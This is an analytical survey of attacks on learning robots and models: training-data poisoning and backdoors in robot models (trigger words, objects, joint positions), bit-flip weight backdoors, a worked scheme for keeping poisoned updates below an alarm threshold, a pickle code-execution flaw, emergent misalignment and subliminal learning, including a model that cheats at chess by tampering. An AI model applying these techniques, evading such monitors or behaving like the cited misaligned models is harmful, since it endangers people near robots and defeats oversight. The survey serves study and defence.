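By this measure, the attack in *BadVLA* averaged between 96% and 98% in simulated tasks with OpenVLA for each of three triggers: a block of pixels added to the image, a red mug and a red stick. The method assumes that the attacker runs the training, as a company that trains models for customers would. In the first of two stages, the attacker changes the part of the model that processes images, so that a picture containing the trigger produces very different internal numbers from the same picture without it. In the second, the attacker keeps that part fixed and trains the rest on clean recordings only. The rest of the model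 never encounters the numbers that the trigger produces during training, so when the trigger appears, the robot moves senselessly and fails in a way the attacker can't choose.

The score doesn't show what a robot did instead of its task, so a robot that freezes can score the same as one that hits somebody. Other studies also use the same name for different quantities. Guo and colleagues measure the share of triggered trials in which the user's task fails, without comparing it with a clean model's failures. In one of their sets of long simulated tasks, a clean model failed 47.7% of the time without the trigger, and the attacked model failed 45.7% of the time with it. The trigger apparently had no effect there, although 45.7% might be mistaken for a partly successful attack. Li and colleagues also warn that a failure may come from the attack or from the model's ordinary limitations.

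### Three planted recordings on a real arm

In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (July 2026), Bühler and Schutera tested the simplest kind of poisoning on a real robot, in which the attacker can only add recordings to a dataset. They used an SO-101, a low-cost arm with six joints, and smolVLA, a small open VLA meant for affordable hardware. The arm had to pick up a blue Lego brick from a random place on a bench and put it on a black square within 30 seconds.

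Training used 320 of the 400 demonstrations that a human operator recorded. Bühler and Schutera made planted recordings by altering copies of genuine ones. In each planted recording, the instruction included the trigger word "!Imperio" and the movement commands kept the arm in one fixed position. They trained three models on the 320 genuine recordings plus zero, one or three planted ones, and tested each model in 120 trials. Thirty of each model's trials used a normal instruction, and the other 90 used an instruction with the trigger word at the beginning, middle or end.

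All three models placed the brick about half the time when given a normal instruction. With the trigger word, the model trained on three planted recordings never placed it, and the model trained on just one succeeded 6.7% of the time, or in about 6 trials out of 90.

Even the clean model succeeded in only 27.8% of trials when the instruction contained the trigger word. It had been taught nothing about the word, but the odd instruction was enough to confuse it. One planted recording therefore lowered the success rate from 27.8% to 6.7%, rather than from 50%. If the success rate without the trigger word stayed exactly the same, the formula from *BadVLA* gives an attack success rate of about 76% for one recording and 100% for three.

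The two attacked models also made the robot behave differently when they received the trigger word. With one planted recording, the arm still moved roughly as it should but was not precise enough to finish the job. With three, it went to the planted position and stayed there, so only the second model did what the attacker had chosen.

Bühler and Schutera trained only one model for each number of planted recordings, and results can vary widely between training runs by chance. In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a different attack, which used a trigger word, by training a model three times with 0.31% of the recordings poisoned each time. The backdoor worked in 31% of triggered trials on average, with a standard deviation of 53 percentage points. This spread suggests that one model learned the trigger almost perfectly and the other two hardly learned it at all. A repeat of the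 smolVLA experiment might therefore need more or fewer than three planted recordings. The result for three is still convincing evidence that that model learned the backdoor, because the arm went to the planted position.

The clean results are also less certain than they look. Thirty trials per model are enough to show that the robot still worked, but a loss of five or ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

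The experiment is relevant outside the lab because many people train robots on recordings shared by strangers. LeRobot, the open robotics platform used in the experiment, had a community collection of 481 datasets with about 22,900 recordings. One per cent of that would be around 230 recordings, which an attacker could make by altering existing ones, without owning a robot. It is not known whether an attacker would need that many. Bühler and Schutera cite work on language models in which about 250 planted samples were enough to poison models of very different sizes. The number of planted recordings may therefore matter more than their share of the dataset, though nobody has shown this for robots.

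### A trigger word that redirects a plan

The backdoors described so far affect a robot's movements. A backdoor in the planning model can cause more elaborate harm, because the robot already has the necessary skills and the attacker only has to change the order in which it uses them and the objects it uses them on. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues built such a backdoor at Binghamton University in New York (*MuTRAP*, 2025) and presented it at IROS, a large robotics conference, in 2026.

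In the system they attacked, a general-purpose language model on a central server writes the robot's plans. The attacker cannot alter that model or the robot's hardware. However, each robot has its own soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that goes to the server with every request and adapts the general model to that robot's work. The attacker either supplies the data for training the soft prompt or carries out the training. In most experiments, about a tenth of the training examples were planted. Each planted example paired a trigger word with a harmful plan. The training goal was the one given above with $\lambda = 1$, so the average error on planted examples counted as much as the average error on clean ones.

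The team tested seven language models with two trigger words each. An attack counted as successful only if the plan contained every harmful step, which happened for 97.3% to 100% of triggered requests. Without a trigger word, the models scored 99.4% to 100% on a measure of safe, normal planning. These percentages are for written plans, most of which were not carried out by a robot.

The physical demonstration used a robot arm on a wheeled base, in front of a table with toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a toy hand. Someone asked it to serve an apple and added a trigger word. The resulting plan had six steps: find the apple, pick it up, put it on the cutting board, find the knife, grab it and cut the hand. The robot carried out the behaviour the attacker had chosen. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, the project's web page, shows one harmful run and one normal run on the real robot, and its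 other videos are simulations. There is no success rate for the real robot.

DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, covered the work for Popular Science. The article explains that the hand was a model, which the headline does not suggest, and mentions that the same team has designed a defence. The backdoor was entirely in the soft prompt. The robot's program and the general model on the server were unchanged, although a photo caption describes the trigger words as able to "reprogram" the robot.

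Al Nahian and colleagues also found that a backdoor may respond to words the attacker didn't choose. When they planted ten trigger words chosen by methods from earlier studies, unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. The model had apparently learned to respond to almost any odd word in that position. Using a program to search for trigger words that the model could more easily tell apart cut this to 2.5%. In the recordings planted to create the smolVLA backdoor, the trigger word appeared only at the beginning of the instruction, but it also worked in the middle and at the end. Unlike someone who adds a minus sign to the Nao's program, someone who plants training data has to train and test a model to find out when the robot will misbehave, and may not be able to test the victim's model.

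### The arm's starting position as a trigger

Guo and colleagues used the angles of the arm's joints at the start of a task as the trigger. This adds nothing to the scene or the instruction, unlike a strange word or a red mug, which might make somebody suspicious. A VLA takes the joint angles as input, so it can learn to associate a particular starting position with different behaviour.

The attacker must poison about 10% of the fine-tuning data but doesn't need access to the victim's model, or even to know which model it is. Guo and colleagues chose the position by having a program search for a change in the joint angles small enough to look natural but large enough for a stand-in model to learn. Triggers found with one model worked about equally well on others.

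The team ran most of its tests on a physical arm of the same type Bühler and Schutera used, with five models and five tasks, including opening a drawer and inserting a peg into a hole. When the arm started from the trigger position, between 89.5% and 98.3% of trials failed, depending on the model and task. From the normal position, the attacked models did only slightly worse than clean ones in most cases. For example, smolVLA's success rate at picking up a block and putting it in a bin fell from 91.0% to 87.8%.

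This attack makes the robot fail but doesn't make it do anything useful for the attacker. Although the planted movements were the correct ones reversed, a trial counted as a successful attack whenever the robot missed its target or dropped the object.

The attacker's difficulty is getting somebody to put the arm in the trigger position later. Guo and colleagues suggest a maintenance technician, who sets the joints to fixed positions as part of the job. The technician could also damage the arm with a spanner or, with the right login, change its settings, but triggering the backdoor would involve nothing that looked unusual on the day. However, the technician would also need a way to get recordings into the training data, or an accomplice who had one.

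The same method has a legitimate use. Someone who publishes a robot dataset could plant a secret starting position in it, then test other people's robots to find out whether they were trained on the data. In trials, the method picked out the right position from a set of candidates 97.3% of the time. A company that had copied the data would have a robot with a backdoor planted by someone else. Whether that robot is compromised depends on whether the data's owner was entitled to plant the behaviour, which people could reasonably dispute.

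### Making a robot finish the attacker's task

Making a robot fail is much easier than making it complete a different task, which may involve hundreds of correct movements. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues published an attack that redirects a robot to a different task by poisoning only 1% of the training data. When a particular object is in view, the robot ignores its instruction, picks up that object and puts it on a plate.

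The attacker must have the model's weights and run the fine-tuning, so the attack requires more access than the low percentage of planted recordings suggests. The attacker first designs a trigger object, using a program that adjusts its surface, size and position until the model responds to it strongly. The attacker then fine-tunes the model with two small sets of added weights, one for the genuine recordings and one for the planted ones, so that the many genuine recordings don't outweigh the few planted ones. The attacker then merges both sets into the model, which leaves no separate part to find and delete. The backdoor partly survives further training on clean data.

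In simulation, across four models and four sets of tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of triggered trials, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier attack using the same amount of planted data. In one set of tasks, the new attack succeeded in 86.4% of triggered trials, and the model still completed 95.2% of its normal tasks without the trigger.

The earlier attacks failed late in the task. Their robots nearly always moved towards the trigger object, and often picked it up, but dropped it in the wrong place or never let go. Under one of these attacks, the robot completed the user's task in only about 6% of triggered trials on one set of tasks, so the attack looked very effective as sabotage, but the robot completed the attacker's task in just 35.6%.

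Most of the improvement seems to come from the design of the trigger object. Without the designed trigger, the rest of the method completed the attacker's task in 20.4% of trials, compared with 68.8% for the designed trigger with ordinary mixed training. An attacker who had a copy of the model but left the training to the victim might therefore achieve much of the improvement, although Huang and colleagues didn't test that case directly.

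The full attack was tested on a real arm with six joints. The robot learned four tasks, such as putting a toy apple in a bowl, each from 200 genuine recordings and two planted ones. When a blue cup, the trigger, was on the table and the instruction was unchanged, the robot put the cup on a plate in 46 of 80 trials. It failed at the user's task in 72, so in 26 trials it completed neither task. Ordinary failures may account for some of those 26, since without the cup the attacked robot completed the user's task in 48 of 80 trials, and one trained without the planted recordings completed it in 50. The 46 successes are harder to explain as accidents, because a robot is unlikely to pick up the wrong object and place it on the attacker's chosen plate by chance.

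### How well the results hold up outside the laboratory

These are all laboratory results and may not hold elsewhere. Many come from simulations, where the lighting never changes and no joint is worn. Five attacks have figures for both simulation and a real arm.

| Attack | What counted as success | In simulation | On a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA*, repeated by Guo and colleagues | The user's task failed | Mostly 80–89% | 54–76% |
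| Xu and colleagues | The gripper opened | 98.7–99.8% | 20% |
| Li and colleagues | The robot did the attacker's task | 48% | 50% |
| Huang and colleagues | The robot did the attacker's task | 80% | 57.5% |
| Guo and colleagues, starting position | The user's task failed | Mostly 81–90% | 90–98% |

The simulated figures for Li and colleagues and for Huang and colleagues come from the same model that each team ran on the real arm. Xu and colleagues used different models in the two settings, which may explain part of the drop in their figures. The tasks also differ between the columns, so each row shows only roughly how much of an attack's effect carries over to a real robot.

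The biggest drop, in Xu and colleagues' work, may have occurred because the trigger's position in the camera image changed. The attacker can only plant data, and wants the robot to open its gripper and drop whatever it is holding. In simulation, this worked with only one or two of the 432 recordings poisoned (0.31%). The trigger was a red mark in the corner of the camera image. Its shape, size and transparency hardly mattered, but moving it to the centre of the image cut the attack's success rate on one model from 99.5% to 0.5%. On the real robot, the trigger was a blue cube on the table. The cube stayed still, but its position in the image changed as the robot and camera moved. The attack worked in only 20% of 200 trials, even though 4% of the recordings were poisoned.

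Using the arm's starting position as the trigger avoids this problem, because joint angles don't change with lighting or viewpoint. This probably explains why that attack worked at least as well on the real arm as in simulation. An attacker could also plant recordings with the trigger object in many different places, but this would take more recordings.

Real robots can therefore have working backdoors, but the researchers had advantages an outside attacker would lack. They knew their planted recordings would go into the training data, and they could put the trigger in front of the robot whenever they liked. An outsider would have to arrange both, possibly months apart, and hope the maker did not discard the recordings in between.

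There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone poisoning a robot's training data outside a laboratory. The closest examples involve chatbots. Bühler and Schutera mention one in which somebody spread text across the internet and it affected Grok, xAI's chatbot.

Attackers may have had easier options. Someone who wanted to control a Unitree humanoid or a Hookii lawnmower could use a shared key or a factory password, without waiting for the manufacturer to train a new model. Most working robots are also still pre-programmed, so they have no training data to poison. Both could change as manufacturers fix such basic flaws and sell more robots that learn.

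A triggered backdoor may look like an ordinary mistake, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. In Bühler and Schutera's experiment, the arm failed about half the time even with a normal instruction, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect that one more failure was deliberate.

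## Behaviour that drifts as a machine keeps learning

A learning robot's behaviour can drift a little each time its maker retrains it, without anybody intending the change, whereas a backdoor adds a behaviour that somebody chose. An attacker who supplies some of the new recordings can push the drift in a chosen direction, and the result may look like ordinary learning.

### A changed world and a changed model

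Machine-learning researchers often use "drift" for a change in the data rather than in the model. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) separates virtual drift, a change in the inputs, from real drift, a change in the right answer for a given input. If the kitchen arm's household buys square mugs, the arm's inputs change, which is virtual drift. Real drift occurs if the owner decides the red mug must be washed by hand, because putting it in the dishwasher is now wrong even though the camera image is the same.

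In both cases the arm may start making mistakes even though its weights are unchanged, and its maker would find no difference by comparing files. The same image would still produce the same movements. The change is in the world rather than the model, so it doesn't count as drift in the sense used here.

The model itself changes when the maker retrains it on recordings from the fleet. Suppose many households have switched to light plastic cups. After retraining, the robots may grip more gently, and a heavy mug may then slip. This drift is accidental, since every recording was genuine and nobody intended the change.

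An attacker can steer this drift by supplying some of the recordings the robot learns from. This is poisoning without a trigger. It changes the robot's usual behaviour instead of adding a hidden exception to it.

### A robot that learns how close to pass

A hypothetical delivery robot works in office corridors and learns how much room to leave when it passes somebody. It stores its passing distance as a single number, $\theta$. Each new recording shows the distance $x$ at which two people passed each other, and the robot updates its number by

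$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(x - \theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ determines how much one recording counts. With $\eta = 0.01$, each recording moves the robot's distance 1% of the way from its present value to the recorded one. Training a one-weight model on squared error updates the weight in the same way.

Suppose an attacker supplies a share $p$ of the recordings, all showing a distance $a$, and the genuine ones average $\mu$. On average, $\theta$ stops moving when it equals the average of all the recordings:

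$$\theta^* = (1-p)\,\mu + p\,a$$

If people normally pass at 1.0 m and 10% of the recordings show 0.2 m, the robot settles at $0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.92$ m, so it passes everybody 8 cm closer. The first planted recording changes this distance by only $0.01 \times (0.2 - 1.0) = -0.008$ m, or 8 mm.

An attacker can evade an alarm that goes off whenever a single update is suspiciously large. If people pass each other at anything from 0.5 to 1.5 m, an ordinary recording can move the robot by up to 5 mm in either direction, so an alarm set below that would go off on genuine data. An alarm set at 10 mm would miss the attack. One set at 6 mm would catch it, but the attacker could switch to recordings that show 0.6 m and supply 20% of the data instead of 10%. Each planted recording would then move the robot by no more than 4 mm, and the robot would still settle at 0.92 m. This works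 because the size of a single step depends on $\eta(\mu - a)$, which doesn't include the attacker's share of the data, $p$, while the final shift depends on $p(\mu - a)$.

A fixed reference test measures the final shift instead. Every night the maker could pause the learning, have the robot pass a dummy in a test corridor, and compare the distance it keeps with the approved 1.0 m. Some tolerance is necessary because ordinary learning also makes $\theta$ wander, by about 1.4 cm if genuine recordings have a standard deviation of 0.2 m. With a tolerance of 5 cm, the robot in the original attack would on average fail the test after about 98 recordings, roughly ten of them planted.

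The test has to compare the robot's current distance with the approved distance, not with the previous night's. At ten recordings a day, the attack shifts the distance by about 8 mm on the first day and by less each later day, so a test against the previous night's distance would pass every time. Even a test against the approved distance can't identify the cause of a change, because the robot would also settle at 0.92 m if its owner moved to an office with narrower corridors. The test also covers only behaviour that somebody thought to measure, and only when no trigger is present.

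The sum changes if the robot learns from its own behaviour. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) distinguishes changes that come from the data from changes that come from a learning algorithm's own choices. Suppose the genuine recordings show the robot's own passes rather than other people's. Their average is then $\theta$ itself, so they never pull the robot back towards 1.0 m, and the formula becomes

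$$\theta^* = (1-p)\,\theta^* + p\,a \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta^* = a$$

The robot ends up at 0.2 m however small the attacker's share is, but a smaller share makes the process slower. With a 10% share, the robot gets halfway there, to 0.6 m, after about 700 recordings.

### What happened to Tay

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, is the best-known public example of a machine that supposedly went wrong by learning from its users. It imitated a young American. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay was meant to get smarter through conversation and would record what users said to tailor its speech to them. Within a day it was posting racist and other offensive messages. Microsoft suspended it after more than 96,000 tweets, according to the encyclopedia article *Tay (chatbot)*.

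Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, published the company's account, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), two days after the launch. Microsoft had built filters into Tay and stress-tested it, and expected it to improve through contact with more people. In the first 24 hours, Lee wrote, a "coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Lee didn't identify the vulnerability or say whether the attack had changed anything in Tay's model.

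It is unclear whether Tay learned to be offensive or only repeated what people fed it. In *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like misuse of a feature than training. eWeek itself described Tay as parroting users at first and later generating offensive remarks of its own. This suggests more than repetition but doesn't prove learning, because a chatbot can produce a new offensive sentence in reply to an offensive conversation without any change to its weights.

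Microsoft could have checked whether its chatbot Tay had drifted by comparing how the version it released and the version it shut down answered a stranger's neutral question. Different answers would have shown that something stored in the system had changed. Microsoft's statement includes no such comparison. According to Microsoft, Tay was compromised because outsiders steered it in a way they had no right to. But it isn't established that Tay drifted, so it is a weak precedent for claims about poisoned training data.

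### Emergent misalignment

Anyone who looked through the delivery robot's planted recordings would see the short distances, but training can also change behaviour that the data do not visibly describe. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on about 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and did not see it in a model fine-tuned on secure code.

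How often it happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study's rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that the training data need not involve code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading the data.

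Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. They compared its internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they named the "toxic persona". When they added this pattern to the original GPT-4o, it gave malicious answers, and when they subtracted it from the fine-tuned models, they got fewer such answers. Apparently training had strengthened something general that made bad advice and much else more likely. In one test, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the change completely.

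Later work suggests the effect is less universal. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with 12 open models, training each twice. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. The misalignment tended to appear late in training. One model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before its other answers got worse. Stopping early would have avoided misalignment in five of the seven training runs where it appeared, while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

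Smaller models can also become misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised a 70-billion-weight model's share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six small models became clearly misaligned, at 18%, when ordinary chat data was mixed into their training. Differences in measurement probably explain some of the disagreement. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall score could misbehave in different ways, for example by deceiving people or by giving dangerous instructions. Fine-tuning on harmless answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, so the bad answers caused the misbehaviour, not fine-tuning itself.

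All of these experiments measured what a model writes. They give a robot's maker a reason to test behaviour outside the task being trained, but they don't show that training an arm on recordings of sloppy towel folding would make it rough with mugs.

### Subliminal learning

Emergent misalignment begins with data that are bad in some way, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also change after training on data with nothing visibly wrong. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student came to prefer the same animal, although its training data contained no mention of any animal. They called this subliminal learning.

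In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences per dataset, after discarding any answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators. In one series, the share of the student model's answers that named a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. One proposed explanation is that a model's outputs are entangled, so training that makes certain numbers more likely unavoidably makes certain words more likely too.

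The effect is fragile. When Nief and colleagues removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training, the wolf's share was only 12.9%. The effect also depended on LoRA, the lighter kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small added set of weights. It was weak if the added set was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Robot developers commonly use LoRA, so calling the effect an artifact is less reassuring for robots than it sounds.

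In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred traits more worrying than a harmless preference for an animal. One teacher model had a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered 23.5% of such prompts in French, and none of the prompts with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without the training.

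In both experiments, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next pieces of text, which carry much more information than the text alone. Someone who can only contribute files to a dataset can pass less information to the student, but may still influence it. Using only ordinary written answers to unrelated questions, Dubiński and colleagues raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% with a modified training method.

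Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls transferred only when teacher and student started from the same base model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a modified form of this transfer that works between different models and persists despite attempts to filter the data. A robot fleet may meet the same-base-model condition anyway, because each version of its model often trains on recordings that the previous version produced. If a hidden trait got into one version, the next might inherit it from recordings that look normal. Subliminal learning would then help to preserve the trait, but it would not explain how the trait first got in. These studies tested language models, so it is still a guess that the same could happen in robots.

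### Which robots learn after delivery

How much of this applies to working robots depends on whether they train on data collected after delivery and whether anyone tests the new weights before a robot uses them.

Research fleets come closest to continuous learning. In *Learning While Deploying*, 16 two-armed robots from the Chinese company AgiBot restocked shelves, made tea and packed shoes while a central computer trained on their recordings. The computer sent new weights to all the robots every 50 training steps. Each run lasted four hours and produced about 60 hours of robot experience, including moments when a person took over to correct a mistake. An earlier system, *SOP* (2026), also connected a fleet to central training.

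The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* learned mainly from their own movements. The project was run by Tsinghua University, Infinigence AI and AgiBot, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026). After an initial stage with human demonstrations and corrections, the training program imitated the robots' movements only from runs that an operator had marked as successful. These labels keep the fleet from simply copying whatever it already does, as other people's passing distances did for the delivery robot. But an operator could also use the labels to make the fleet hastier, without altering any recordings, by repeatedly marking careful runs as failures and hasty ones as successes.

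Commercial robots seem to learn mostly when a new version of their model is released. Physical Intelligence (2025), which develops models for other companies' robots, trained its $\pi^*_{0.6}$ model on demonstrations, corrections from human operators and the robot's own attempts. Adding the corrections and attempts more than doubled the number of espresso drinks the robot made per hour. The company's models also run in a San Francisco laundromat and in customers' warehouses, where remote staff step in when a robot gets stuck. In an account published by Physical Intelligence (2026), its partner Ultra says these interventions supply data for the "next model iteration". A robot may therefore not learn from its mistakes until a new version arrives.

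Company announcements can make the learning sound more immediate than it is. 1X (2026) said its household humanoid NEO was "Starting to Learn On Its Own", but described the new ability in the same press release as an AI update. Figure, another humanoid maker, also uses numbered versions. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes, where the robots completed 56% of trials.

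Updating robots in separate releases gives a maker time to run a fixed reference test. The 96-robot project split its 120 trials of each policy between two robots. During training, each robot finished a phone-packaging run about every four minutes. At that rate, testing one policy would take around four hours, as long as an entire run of *Learning While Deploying*, so nobody could repeat the test every 50 training steps. A fleet that updates that often would need much quicker tests, perhaps in simulation, or a limit on how far its behaviour may change between full tests.

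Even when there is time for a test, it may not cover the right behaviour. These companies mostly publish success rates, speed and the number of times a person had to step in. A robot that passed people 8 cm closer might well score better on all three.

### Whether drift without an attacker is a compromise

Suppose the delivery robot has drifted to 0.92 m and no attacker was involved. It is not compromised by the definition used so far, because nobody without authority changed it or can steer it. The maker decided to have the robot learn and chose the recordings it learns from, so the drift is a malfunction or a poor design, like a worn gearbox. Calling it a compromise would send investigators looking for an intruder who doesn't exist, when the fault is in the maker's choice of data.

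There is also a reasonable case for calling the drifted robot compromised, if the word means that people can no longer rely on the machine to do what they approved. The maker tested and sold a robot that kept a metre away, and nobody with authority approved 0.92 m either. The person in the corridor is in the same position whether a saboteur or a narrower office caused the robot to pass 8 cm closer. An engineer who finds the change will often not know which it was, and in both cases should probably stop the learning and go back to the last version that passed the test.

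The narrower meaning of "compromised", which requires an attacker, seems more useful, mainly because an attacker can adapt to a repair, unlike an innocent cause of drift such as a narrow corridor. Removing the bad recordings fixes innocent drift, but an attacker can send different ones the next day. Uncertainty about the cause is a good reason to treat a drifted robot as possibly compromised until somebody has checked, but the two conditions are still different, and the law may also give the maker different duties in each.

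Drift and compromise can still be very hard to tell apart. Suppose the robot does learn from people who walk past it, and some teenagers in the building like to squeeze by at 20 cm. The maker chose to have it learn from whoever passes, so the robot that copies them has merely drifted. Then the teenagers notice that it is copying them, and keep doing it to make the robot brush against their teachers. They are now steering the robot without authorization, so it is compromised. The recordings from before and after they noticed could be identical, and so could the value of $\theta$.

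## Cases that blur the line between recoding and learning

Some attacks fit neither recoding, where a person writes a robot's new behaviour, nor drift, where training produces it. An attacker can edit learned weights without training anything, send ordinary malicious code to the software that runs a model, or steer a robot without changing its code or weights. It helps to classify these attacks by what changed, how it changed, and whether the change lasts.

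### Editing learned weights directly

A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, or zeros and ones. In a common 16-bit format, the value of a weight is

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{128}\right)$$

One bit holds the sign $s$, eight bits hold $e$, which sets the rough size, and seven hold $m$, which refines it. The effect of flipping a bit (changing a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0) depends on which bit it is. For example, a weight of 0.5 has $e = 126$ and $m = 0$. Flipping its last bit gives about 0.504, flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the first bit of $e$ gives about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

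In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two robot models a backdoor by flipping only 68 bits. The models were OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA whose weights come to roughly 120 billion bits, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. The trigger was a red mug unrelated to the robot's task.

On the set of tasks where the attack was weakest, OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.2% with the red mug in view before the flips and 9.9% afterwards. In clean scenes, which had no added objects, it completed 97.6% before and 98.0% after. Across both models and four sets of tasks, the attack success rate, calculated with the formula from *BadVLA*, ranged from 90.22% to 100%. The models' success in clean scenes fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

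The backdoor was fairly specific to the red mug. With green, blue, yellow or cyan mugs, OpenVLA-OFT still completed more than 92% of its tasks. It did worse with orange mugs, and its success rate fell to 64.9% in one position, perhaps because orange is close to red. In the attack by Al Nahian and colleagues, words unrelated to the planted triggers also sometimes set off the harmful plan.

Sixty of the flips make part of the model respond to the mug, and the other eight let that response disrupt the robot's movements. Zhao and colleagues tested the two groups separately on GR00T, with the mug in view. The unaltered model succeeded in 380 of 400 trials. It succeeded in 380 with only the sixty flips, 379 with only the eight, and 30 with all 68. An engineer who found one group and tested its effect would have seen almost nothing wrong. By contrast, anyone who can read the Nao's program can see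 what the minus sign does.

The attacker also needs a computer search to find the right bits. When the team flipped 68 random bits in OpenVLA-OFT instead, the robot failed every trial, with or without the mug. Vanderelst and Winfield wrote their minus sign themselves. Here the attacker still edits the weights directly, but decides only that the robot should fail near a red mug, and a program works out which bits to flip. This search is a bit like training, although the robot's model isn't trained on anything.

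The attacker must have the model's weights, be able to observe its internal activity, change chosen bits in the copy that the robot runs, and put the mug in front of the camera. The attacker doesn't need the training data or control over training. Weights are easy to get when a developer publishes them, but changing bits inside somebody else's robot is much harder, and the study assumes the attacker can do it.

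Zhao and colleagues mention Rowhammer, a way of flipping bits in a memory chip by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows, as a reason to take the threat seriously. However, they report no flips in real memory, and all their robot tasks were simulated. Rowhammer also works only on the bits that are vulnerable in a particular chip, so an attacker might not be able to flip all 68. The study is good evidence that a tiny edit to the weights can create a backdoor, but it doesn't show whether anyone could make that edit from outside the robot.

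How long the backdoor lasts depends on where the attacker makes the edit. In the experiments, the altered weights stayed the same while the robot worked. If an attacker flipped bits only in a real robot's working memory, the backdoor would disappear when the robot next loaded its weights from storage. An intruder with root access could edit the stored file instead, and the backdoor would survive a restart.

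*FlipVLA* resembles the attack on the ABB arm's settings, in which Quarta and colleagues changed a number without changing the code that used it. But the numbers altered in *FlipVLA* are weights, and the result is the kind of backdoor that usually comes from poisoning. "Recoding" describes how the attacker made the change, but it suggests that a person could read the result. "Drift" is wrong because no training took place.

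### Malicious code sent to a model's software

A file shared as a trained model may also contain an ordinary program. Much robot-learning software uses Python, which has a storage format called pickle. A pickle file holds steps for rebuilding the saved object, and these steps can include running any code. Developers have often shared trained models in this format, so a person who loads a stranger's model may run the stranger's code before the model produces any movement.

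A flaw in LeRobot, Hugging Face's open robotics platform, involved the same format, pickle, but the malicious code would arrive in a network message instead of a model file. LeRobot lets a robot send its camera images to a separate computer, called a policy server, which runs the model and sends back movements. According to VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), the official vulnerability record, both the robot's software and the server unpacked pickle data without checking who had sent it. Anyone who could reach either over the network could run code on it without a password.

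The record rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions up to 0.5.1 as affected. According to a US government assessment added in April 2026, a demonstration of the attack existed and an attacker could automate it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that LeRobot had nearly 24,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Stars measure interest in the software, and probably far fewer robots use the vulnerable network link.

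This attack is a form of recoding, though it can resemble deceptive input because the malicious message can replace one that should contain a robot's observations. The code runs as soon as the software unpacks the message, before any model processes an image. The model has learned nothing from the attack and may work perfectly, so even extensive testing of the model could find no fault.

The attacker may not need to change any stored files either. Code that exists only in working memory disappears when the program stops, unless it has first installed something more permanent. While it runs, it can do anything the program's account allows. That might include overwriting the weights, in which case the attacker would have used ordinary malicious code to change learned behaviour.

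### Steering a robot with signs and speech

A deceptive picture or sentence reaches the model and can change what the robot does without changing its code or weights. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, a June 2026 report from a security conference in Taiwan, describes a demonstration by VicOne with a robot dog. The company had trained the dog to take up a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and to make a heart shape with its front legs when it saw a picture of a smiling woman.

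A researcher then put a conference flyer in front of the woman's picture. The flyer had large, bold words about combat posture, readiness for battle and detecting hostility. The dog's model processed the new image, and the dog punched instead of making a heart.

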